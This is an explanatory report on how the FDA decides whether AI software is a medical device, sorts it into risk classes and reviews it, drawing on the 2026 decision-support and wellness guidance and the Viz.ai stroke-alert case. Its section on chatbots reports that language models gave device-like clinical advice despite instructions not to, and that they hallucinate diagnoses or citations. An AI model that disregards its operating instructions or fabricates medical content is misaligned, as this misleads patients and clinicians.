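# How the US Food and Drug Administration classifies AI-based medical software by risk and what validation it requires

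## The legal and technical background

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which range from tongue depressors to pacemakers and include a good deal of software. A program that marks a suspected tumour on a scan, for example, is a medical device under US law, and its maker must meet requirements that increase with the harm the program could do.

Many of these programs now use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning, in which an algorithm builds a model from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The FDA regulates AI only when it is part of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agency handles AI-enabled devices as it handles any others. The FDA can therefore have authority over a dose calculator that applies a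 fixed textbook formula but not over a hospital billing system that runs on the most advanced model on the market.

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of that list, counted 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, with the most recent decision dated 29 June. Of these, 42 date from 1995 to 2015 and 335 from 2025 alone. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same total and reports that 1,230 of the devices belong to radiology and 1,553 came through 510(k) clearance, the route for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that there were more than 1,500.

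These totals are approximate. The FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive. Staff find the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, so they can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. The FDA also adds some decisions late. The list held 691 devices in October 2023, but IntuitionLabs found 807 decisions from the same period in the September 2026 version. Each entry records a decision on one submission, so a product that went through review twice can appear twice.

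### What makes something a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA most of its powers, contains the four-part legal definition of a medical device. Lawyers also cite the section by its place in the U.S. Code, 21 U.S.C. 321(h).

- The thing must be an instrument, apparatus, machine, implant or "other similar or related article". Components and accessories count.
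- It must appear in one of two official compendia, or its maker must intend it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or a function of the body.
- It must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or depend on the body metabolising it. This condition keeps drugs out, since the statute defines a drug in nearly the same words about disease.
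- It must not be one of the software functions that Congress has excluded in section 520(o) of the same Act, such as administrative support for a hospital.

Software meets the third condition because it has no chemical action and is not metabolised. Whether it counts as a device depends almost entirely on what its maker intends it for.

The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a federal regulation, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA may infer that intent from labelling claims, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The managers' private intentions do not settle the matter, and neither does a disclaimer on the box if the design and sales pitch contradict it.

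A model that outlines dark patches on photographs of skin is probably not a device if a company sells it to medical schools as a training drill. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, lists educational tools for health professionals among the products that are likely not devices. The same model, with no change to its code, is a device if the company sells it to dermatologists with a brochure about catching melanoma early.

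Doctors often use authorised products for purposes outside the labelling. Under the regulation, the FDA will not treat a company as intending such a use solely because the company knows about it, but the agency can still consider other evidence, such as a sales team that encourages the practice. Intended use can also change after a product leaves its maker. A distributor that sells someone else's software for a new purpose has to supply labelling for that purpose.

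### Software alone and software in a machine

Software as a medical device (SaMD) serves a medical purpose by itself, without being part of a hardware device. The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* adopts this definition from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The agency also distinguishes SaMD from software that manufacturers use to make or maintain devices.

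According to the FDA's *What are examples of Software as a Medical Device?*, software that connects to a hardware device still counts as software as a medical device (SaMD) if the hardware does not need it to achieve its own medical purpose. A program that reads chest X-rays on an ordinary office computer is SaMD, but the code that drives a medication pump's motor is not, because the pump cannot do its job without it.

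The device rules apply to both kinds of software, and the FDA's list of AI devices includes both. The distinction matters mostly when reading the FDA's documents, because some cover only SaMD.

The Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the part of the FDA that handles medical devices, is responsible for all of this. It includes the Digital Health Center of Excellence, whose launch the agency announced on 22 September 2020, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *FDA Launches the Digital Health Center of Excellence*. Its task is to coordinate digital health work across the agency, according to the FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence*. As of August 2026, Michelle Tarver directed the device centre and Rick Abramson directed the Center of Excellence, according to an FDA news release.

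### Which documents bind

Rules and proposals on medical AI vary widely in legal force. Statutes, which Congress passes, rank highest, and the FDA cannot waive them by policy. Regulations rank next. The FDA writes them under powers granted by statute, issues them in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and collects them in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the Code's *Food and Drug Administration regulations, recommendations, and agreements* (2016), the FDA may enforce the provisions of regulations as legal requirements, although a regulation can also contain recommendations.

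An order is also binding, but it applies to only one device or one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two new orders. One covers software that predicts how tissue responds after ablation, a procedure that destroys diseased tissue in place. The other covers software that analyses images from a capsule camera that the patient swallows. Each order puts its type of software in Class II, the middle of the three legal risk classes, and sets special controls, which are requirements specific to that type. Both classifications took effect in December 2023, almost three years before the FDA published the orders.

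Guidance ranks below all of these. It explains how the FDA interprets the law or what policy it follows, and it creates no legal duty for anyone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), companies may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and the regulations, and the FDA may not write "must" or "required" in guidance except to describe an existing legal duty. But FDA staff may depart from final guidance only with a good justification and a supervisor's agreement, so a company that follows it has a fair idea of what reviewers will ask for, while a company that doesn't should expect to explain its approach.

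Draft guidance is a proposal for final guidance. For important or controversial subjects, the FDA normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then revises it. It may issue a second draft before the final version. In some cases it skips the draft, puts the guidance into effect immediately and takes comments afterwards.

A discussion paper comes earlier still and sets no policy. Under the regulation on guidance, the FDA may seek outside views before it drafts anything, but it may not use informal documents to announce new expectations to the broad public for the first time. In its discussion paper on generative AI, issued on 18 August 2026, the FDA suggested possible approaches, asked questions and took comments until 19 October. The 2024 committee briefing has similar standing and carries a disclaimer on its first page of text that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

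In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of AI software describe certain future changes in advance and then make them without a new submission. Congress wrote the idea into statute in 2022, and the FDA later issued final guidance on what a plan for such changes should contain, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company using one of these plans must meet the conditions in the statute, but the guidance is not binding.

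### Before and after marketing

The FDA sets requirements that apply before and after a product's release. Before release, the agency may review evidence and decide whether the company can sell the device. The device's risk class determines how demanding this review is, and the lowest-risk devices are generally exempt.

Companies whose devices don't need FDA review before sale must still follow the general controls, which apply to every class of device. These include registering the business, listing the device with the FDA, reporting adverse events and, unless an exemption applies, running a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing and making the product.

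The FDA's *Postmarket Requirements (Devices)* describes duties to report malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths once a device is on sale. The agency can also demand further studies of some devices. Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report these events. Doctors and patients may report problems voluntarily, and the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* encourages them to do so.

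A 2022 law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to include in their FDA applications a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after release.

The FDA's system for regulating medical devices developed around hardware. The agency reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer that wants to change it substantially usually has to file again. This suits a hip implant better than software whose developer wants to retrain it every few months.

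### How developers build and score a model

Machine learning and device law use some of the same terms in different ways. The FDA publishes a glossary that explains most of these terms, but it is intended for general education and has no legal force.

Developers build a model from training data, for instance thousands of scans that radiologists have labelled. They use tuning data to choose among a few candidate versions, then measure the chosen version's performance on test data, which were not used in either earlier step. Test data should be independent of the other two sets, because a model can fit its training examples so closely that it does well on them and badly on new patients. Engineers often call the tuning step "validation", so a "validation accuracy" in an engineering paper may be only a tuning score. The FDA avoids that usage because the word has a specific meaning in its regulations.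 Clinical validation, by contrast, is evidence that the output is accurate and meaningful for the intended use in the intended patients.

Scoring a model also requires a reference standard, the best available way to determine the truth, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people have a scan, the reference standard shows that 50 have cancer, and the software flags 140.

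| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software flags the scan | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, in this example 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 45 of 140, or about 32%. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

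This is because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones in this group. If the same software were used in a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 180 people correctly and 80 wrongly, raising the positive predictive value to 69%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less useful. It is 90% in the original table, but a program that never flagged anybody would reach 95%.

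Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most models produce a score, and the developer picks the cut-off above which the software flags a case. A lower cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

Any of these numbers can change after release. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the software now catches only 35 of the 50 cancers, sensitivity has dropped to 70% even though the program hasn't changed. This is called performance drift. A common cause is data drift, in which the patients, equipment or medical practices that produce the model's inputs become different from those reflected in its training data.

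Drift can affect a locked model, which always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. Its maker can retrain it and release a new locked version. A continually learning or "unlocked" model changes its behaviour as it takes in new data, so earlier test results may no longer apply to it. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any unlocked AI devices.

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, that resembles the data it learned from. A large language model is a generative AI model that learns relationships between words from enormous collections of writing and uses them to predict a response. Many of these models are foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. The FDA's 2024 briefing says a foundation model is generally not a device itself, because its developer does not usually intend it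 for a medical purpose. A company that builds a diagnostic product on a foundation model may well be making a device, and often knows little about how the underlying model was developed.

These systems are hard to assess under both the legal test and the statistical one. They can give different answers to the same question, and they can hallucinate, which means generating false content that looks authentic. The FDA gives the example of a product that summarises a patient's visit to the doctor. If it hallucinates, it may add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, and a clerical tool has then done something that looks like medicine. Free text also doesn't sort into "flagged" and "not flagged", so somebody first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

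## When AI software counts as a medical device

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and that section removes five kinds of software function from the definition. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the wording of the first four, and the agency covers decision support in separate guidance. The excluded functions are:

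- administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules and stock control
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as the function is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease
- electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart
- storing, transferring, converting or displaying test results and other device data, without interpreting them
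- some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care

The exclusions apply to individual functions rather than whole products, so one app can contain both device and non-device functions. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds that an excluded function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the Secretary can bring it back under device law by a final order, after notice and a comment period. A function that meets the statutory criteria for Class III, the highest risk class, remains a device even if it otherwise fits an exclusion.

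### The four conditions for decision support

Decision support escapes device law only if it meets four conditions in the statute. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, goes through them in turn. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body;
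2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

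The first condition keeps software that reads medical images under device law, even if it only enhances an image or measures a structure in it, and even if a doctor checks the result. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and photographs of skin as medical images. It also counts images taken for non-medical purposes if the software analyses them for a medical one. The radiology programs that make up most of the FDA's list of AI devices therefore cannot qualify for this exclusion.

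Signals are harder to recognise. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, so a continuous glucose monitor's readings are a pattern, while a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. In its examples, five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor form a pattern, but a program that uses a lung patient's average daily step count can still fall outside the device definition. The 2026 text adds that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern.

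The medical-information condition largely complements this rule. A radiologist's written report is medical information, but the scan behind it is an image. A program that reads the scan would therefore be a device, while one that reads the report might not be, even if both give the same advice about the same patient. In 2022 the FDA limited the patient information that qualified to the kind that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients. It now also accepts less familiar information if well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance.

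Software for patients fails the third condition because its user is not a health professional. The FDA defines a professional as someone with a licence, registration or certification to administer health care, which includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. For example, the FDA counts a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood sugar and expected exercise as a device. The exclusion depends on a trained reader who can overrule the software, and most patients lack the training to do that.

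Software that fails this condition is not always fully regulated, because under other policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a planned draft revision of one of these policies, which covers device software functions.

To meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show what is known and unknown about the patient. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device even though its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, because the doctor cannot tell which items in the record it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables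 drove the recommendation.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In September 2022, the FDA published its first final guidance interpreting these conditions. It replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January to delete leftover wording about urgent decisions.

Much of the revision relies on enforcement discretion, under which a product is legally a device but the FDA chooses not to apply its requirements. The Cures Act expressly preserves this power. A pilot called TEMPO similarly lets some digital health companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. For a company, the immediate effect is similar to exclusion from the device definition, because it can sell its product without a submission. But the FDA can end the policy by rewriting its guidance, and the product would then need whatever authorisation its class requires. According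 to the FDA's webinar slides, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the agency proposed enforcement discretion for some decision support software in a 2019 draft but left it out of the 2022 version.

The table compares the current text with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

| Software function | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a professional one specific recommendation | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
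| Gives a risk score for a specific disease | Device | Enforcement discretion in some of the FDA's examples, device in others |
| Supports an urgent decision | Device, because it fails the third and fourth conditions | Device, because it fails the fourth |
| Explains its basis to the professional | Maker should summarise the "logic or methods" | Maker should summarise the "general approach", in detail that suits the user |

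Developers had complained that the FDA's 2022 reading forced them to add artificial choices to their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Others, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

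The FDA took its earlier position because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. It thought a doctor was more likely to accept a single answer than to weigh up a list. In the 2026 text, the FDA still discusses automation bias, but only in relation to independent review, and has removed the sentence about single answers. It offers no new evidence that single answers are safer than it had supposed.

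The FDA's reading of the statute has changed less than its enforcement policy. Its slides for a town hall on 11 March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), mark each single-output example as failing the third condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change significant but "a bit confusing". The confusion is understandable because the FDA does not define when "only one option is clinically appropriate". One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but doctors may well have several reasonable drugs to choose from in that situation.

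The same uncertainty applies to risk scores. In 2022 the FDA said that any risk probability or score for a specific disease was a specific output and so failed the third condition, but the 2026 text omits that statement. The agency now intends not to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still oversee a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or one that adds genetic data with no established relevance. It also intends to exercise enforcement discretion for a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not for one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements.

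But the FDA also kept a program that predicts heart failure hospitalisation on its list of devices, calling it time-critical without mentioning a time horizon. A company with a 30-day readmission score could find support for classifying it as a device or as a non-device.

The FDA changed other examples as well. A program that used a diagnosis and biopsy to name a specific chemotherapy drug was a device in 2022, but in 2026 a program that tells a doctor that a patient belongs to the population on a chemotherapy drug's label can be a non-device. The FDA also dropped from its device list a program that identifies possible opioid addiction from prescription patterns, family history and geographical data, and did not say how it would treat such a program now.

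For urgent decisions, the change mostly affects the legal reasoning rather than the result. A professional under time pressure is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation, so the software still fails the review condition. Enforcement discretion requires the software to meet every condition except the third, so software that gives a single urgent recommendation does not qualify.

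For the review condition, the FDA now advises makers to avoid information overload and to put the information most relevant to the decision first. It still recommends that they describe their data and validation results. It also kept the mammogram example unchanged, which suggests that it has relaxed how makers should present the explanation more than what the explanation should contain.

### Wellness products

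The FDA published *General Wellness* (2026) on the same day as the decision-support revision. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links both to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. The wellness policy is broader than the statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software because it also covers hardware and some products whose makers mention a disease. The FDA does not intend to examine whether products within the policy are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the device rules.

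A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology that needs specific controls, such as a laser. The maker may make claims about sleep, fitness, stress or weight. It may also claim that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic disease or "may help living well with" one, if the connection is generally accepted in medicine. An app that tracks sleep and exercise can therefore claim to help people live well with anxiety, but not to treat an anxiety disorder.

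The main change in 2026 is that the FDA now accepts that a non-invasive sensor may estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability for wellness purposes. The agency had previously regarded products that measure blood pressure as devices because of the link with hypertension, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). A 2025 warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP left the industry confused about which claims it could make, according to Mondaq's *Digital Health Policy*. To qualify as a wellness product, a sensor must not substitute for an authorised device or guide specific clinical action, and its maker must validate any values that mimic clinical ones. A wristband that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse can qualify, but a glucose patch with microneedles cannot because the needles pierce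 the skin, even if its label tells people with diabetes not to use it.

The FDA considers a product's advertising, user interface and functions as well as its labelling. A product falls outside the policy if it includes diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance, claims of clinical accuracy or alarms that call for specific medical action. When a reading falls outside the wellness range, the product may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal. A wristband that detects dangerously high blood pressure therefore can't tell the wearer that the reading is dangerous without losing its unregulated status.

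The FDA cautions that a product covered by the policy is not necessarily safe or effective. The agency also gives no example of a chatbot, although the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* names wellness chatbots among the products whose status had become unclear.

### Five products near the line

A hospital program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff is a device under both versions of the decision-support guidance. It can pass the first two conditions if its inputs are ordinary medical information, but it fails the third because an alert is a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. If it uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, it is analysing a pattern and fails the first two as well.

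A large language model that proposes a diagnosis to a doctor is harder to classify. The FDA's 2026 examples include software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to produce a list of possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Software that produces a list can be a non-device, and software that produces a single diagnosis can receive enforcement discretion, provided the doctor reviews and finalises the output. This changes if the maker also intends the model to analyse a heart trace or a photograph of a rash, because that input fails the first condition.

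Even a model that uses only text must meet the review condition. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, argues that generative models cannot. On this view, the basis of an answer is a series of internal probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and an explanation the model writes afterwards is just more output. Citations don't solve the problem, because the model may invent them or attach a real source to a claim it does not support.

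The argument relies on a stricter standard than the FDA's. The agency recommends a summary of the software's general approach and lists machine learning as an example, so a doctor need not be able to trace the calculation. But the doctor does need to know what data the maker relied on, how the software performed in validation and how its logic applies to the patient. In another FDA example, a program that ranks depression treatments is a device partly because it does not supply the full reports of the studies behind its ranking. A product that retrieves named guidelines and shows how the patient matches them has a plausible case for not being a device. That case is weak for software that returns only a diagnosis and a fluent paragraph of reasons, particularly if the seller knows little about the underlying model's training data.

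AI note-takers, which listen to a consultation and draft the record, are usually not regulated as medical devices. Their makers can argue that a tool for writing down a conversation has no diagnostic purpose, but the statute's exclusions do not fit these tools neatly. The FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended For Administrative Support* treats administrative functions as likely not devices, but the statute's list of such functions covers matters like billing and scheduling and does not mention clinical notes. The exclusion for patient records is a closer fit. It requires that health professionals, or people they supervise, create or review the records, that the records are part of certified health information technology, and that the function does not interpret them to diagnose or treat disease.

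A note-taking tool that suggests diagnoses has to meet the four decision-support conditions to avoid counting as a medical device. A tool that analysed the patient's voice for signs of illness would fail, because the conditions rule out software that analyses a signal, and the FDA puts software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough in that category. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with administrative tools for now because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

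In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need a premarket submission. The healthy-lifestyle exclusion could justify this position, although the decision-support exclusion could not, because the readings form a pattern and the user is not a healthcare professional. The sensor remains a device, but the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains that the Cures Act provides for products that combine device and non-device functions. The sensor also pierces the skin, but this does not affect the statutory exclusion, because the low-risk test comes from the wellness guidance rather than the statute. The company's position therefore depends on what the feature recommends. Advice on how a meal or a walk affects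 glucose can count as lifestyle advice, but advice on insulin or on treating low blood sugar could not.

The fifth case is a consumer chatbot whose user asks about chest pain. Its status as a device depends first on whether the company intends it for medical use, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. If the chatbot did meet the definition of a device, neither exclusion would apply. The decision-support exclusion would not cover it because the user is a patient and the decision may be urgent, and the healthy-lifestyle exclusion would not because whether to call an ambulance is a question about disease.

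### The dispute over general chatbots

Martin and Peile (2026), writing for a health law centre at Harvard, argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, is an unregulated medical device. In their view, its intended use includes symptom-based diagnosis and referral, and it has no real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes. They conclude that the FDA should have an obligation to intervene. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, make a similar case about language models that behave like therapists, citing documented harms that include suicides.

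In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested two popular large language models, neither of which the FDA had authorised for decision support. Across a range of scenarios, the models readily gave the kind of advice that would make decision-support software a medical device. According to the paper's preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), they did so despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidelines.

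The preprint dates from September 2024, so the models are more than two years old and the result doesn't establish a failure rate for current ones. The 2022 guidance was also still in force, and the FDA might now exercise enforcement discretion for some output that was device-like then, such as a single diagnosis for a doctor. The study still gives a reason to doubt that a company can keep a general model outside regulation simply by instructing it not to produce device-like output.

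Many people also use chatbots this way. A researcher told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey reported using them for mental health. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for clinical decisions, despite statements accompanying the models that people should not. Warnings within the answers themselves have become rare. EMARKETER describes a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical queries from 2022 included a warning, compared with 1% from 2025. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning.

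The counterargument is that device status under the statute depends on what the maker intends, and widespread medical use is not the same as intent. People also look up chest pain in search engines and encyclopedias, which doesn't make those medical devices. A model that can answer almost any question will answer medical ones, though its maker may have done nothing to promote that use. The missing warnings don't settle the point, since failing to discourage a use is different from offering the product for it.

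This reply works better for a general assistant than for a health product. A company that gives a chatbot a health brand and invites questions about symptoms is providing evidence of its intent, even if it adds a disclaimer. A chatbot's claim to be a therapist is similar evidence, at least when it comes from the company's design or marketing rather than a stray answer. The regulation also protects companies that merely know of a use only when the product is authorised, so the maker of a chatbot without FDA authorisation can argue by analogy to the rule but can't rely on it directly.

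Under current law, Martin and Peile have a stronger case against a dedicated health chatbot than anyone has against a general one. Some campaigners want oversight regardless of how a company markets its chatbot, but that would require moving away from intended use, which the FDA cannot do through guidance. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

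## The three legal risk classes and the routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by the controls needed to give reasonable assurance of their safety and effectiveness. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and adverse event reporting. A device belongs in Class II if general controls are not enough but the FDA knows enough about that type of device to write special controls that provide the remaining assurance. A device belongs in Class III if the FDA does not know enough to write such controls and the device sustains life, plays a major role in preventing serious harm to health, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), in which the FDA reviews each device on its own evidence.

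The class therefore depends on both what the FDA knows about a device and how dangerous it is. A device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress set up the system, starts in Class III automatically. According to the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), this happens "regardless of the level of risk posed by the new device". The device stays in Class III until the FDA puts it in a lower class or finds it equivalent to a device that doesn't need premarket approval.

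The FDA classifies types of device rather than individual products. Each type has its own section in the Code of Federal Regulations, which describes what the device does and is for, and gives its class and any special controls. The eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, which covers diagnostic radiology, includes all three classes. Hardware that stores medical images is in Class I and exempt from FDA review before sale. Software that enhances images or takes measurements from them for a doctor to interpret is in Class II. Class III includes an electric light that shines through the breast to help a doctor look for cancer.

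Three-letter product codes divide some types further. The FDA database, for example, lists code QAS under section 892.2080, in Class II, with the 510(k) route to market. Most software that detects or assesses disease on scans falls under four types, all in Class II.

| Section of 21 CFR | What the software does | What testing must show | Product codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Characterises a lesion as suspicious for cancer | Doctors read images better with it | POK |
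| 892.2070 | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Doctors read images better with it | MYN |
| 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans without marking a location | Triage is effective | QAS, QFM |
| 892.2090 | Finds and characterises fractures, lesions or other signs of disease | Doctors detect and diagnose better with it | QBS, QDQ |

### What each route demands

Unless its device type is exempt, a company usually looks first for a predicate, a legally marketed device to compare its own with. It then submits a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 513(i) of the Act, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ only if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If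 the FDA agrees that the device meets these conditions, it clears the device for sale under the general controls and any special controls for its type. The cleared device can serve as a predicate for others.

De Novo classification is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The company must show that general controls, alone or together with special controls, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Companies originally had to file a 510(k) and fail before requesting De Novo classification, but a 2012 law lets them apply directly. If the request succeeds, the FDA creates a new device type in Class I or II, with special controls if Class II. Competitors can then use the first product as a predicate, so they don't need a De Novo request or a PMA.

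A PMA applicant has no predicate to rely on. FDA regulations require valid scientific evidence that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and that it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. The FDA can attach conditions to an approval, such as further studies or limits on sale. The approval covers only the applicant's device, so a competitor with a nearly identical product needs its own.

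Suppose a company's software finds 88% of the nodules on a set of chest X-rays. For a 510(k), the company would have to show that this performance is as good as the predicate's and that the software passes any tests in the special controls. For a PMA, it would have to show that software performing at this level does patients more good than harm. A 510(k) can include extensive clinical data, but the legal question is still how the device compares with the predicate.

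Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Mesko counted 1,553 devices cleared this way, about 96% of the September 2026 list. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar share among 691 devices up to 2023, of which 668 had 510(k) clearances, 20 had De Novo classifications and three had PMAs. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 AI devices from 2024. All were in Class II, and 159 came through 510(k) and nine through De Novo.

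Speed is one likely reason. In that 2024 group, the median time from submission to decision was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request, which the FDA must by statute decide within 120 days. A company that can find a plausible predicate therefore has good reason to use it, even if its product is new in most other respects.

### Viz.ai's stroke alert

Viz.ai's ContaCT shows how one De Novo decision can open a route to market for many later products. The software analyses CT angiograms (scans that show the blood vessels) of patients who may be having a stroke. If it finds signs of a blockage in a large brain vessel, it sends an alert to a specialist's phone. A radiologist still reads every scan. Viz.ai applied on 29 September 2017, and the FDA put the software in Class II on 13 February 2018.

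Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the evidence. Viz.ai ran the software on 300 stored scans from two US sites, and about half the scans showed a large blockage. Neuroradiologists supplied the reference standard, with an extra reader to settle disagreements. Sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%). Both beat goals the company had set in advance, which the FDA blacked out in the public version. Most hospitals will see a blockage in far fewer than half of their scans, so a larger share of alerts will be false in practice than in the test.

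The company also compared notification times. Only 85 of the 300 cases had a record of when the radiologist notified a specialist, and the software had also caught a blockage in 44 of those. In these 44 cases, the software took an average of 7.3 minutes to send its alert, compared with 58.7 minutes for the radiologists' notifications. The software's alert came first in 42 of them.

This comparison favours the software because it leaves out the blockages the software missed. The software's times also came from processing stored scans, whereas the radiologists' came from ordinary hospital work. The FDA acknowledged that the selection of cases might have introduced some bias but thought the 51-minute difference was large enough to outweigh it. That is plausible for notification times, but Viz.ai did not measure whether patients received treatment sooner or recovered better. For evidence of those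 benefits, the FDA relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives the average patient 4.2 more days of healthy life.

Viz.ai did not test whether doctors read scans better with its software, because the software only sends alerts. The FDA reasoned that if the software missed a blockage, the patient would still receive the usual standard of care, and that a false alarm would take only a little of a specialist's time. This assumes that staff treat a scan without an alert as urgently as they did before they had the software. The FDA did not take this entirely for granted, since its list of risks includes delays to other patients' scans and the use of alerts as a diagnosis.

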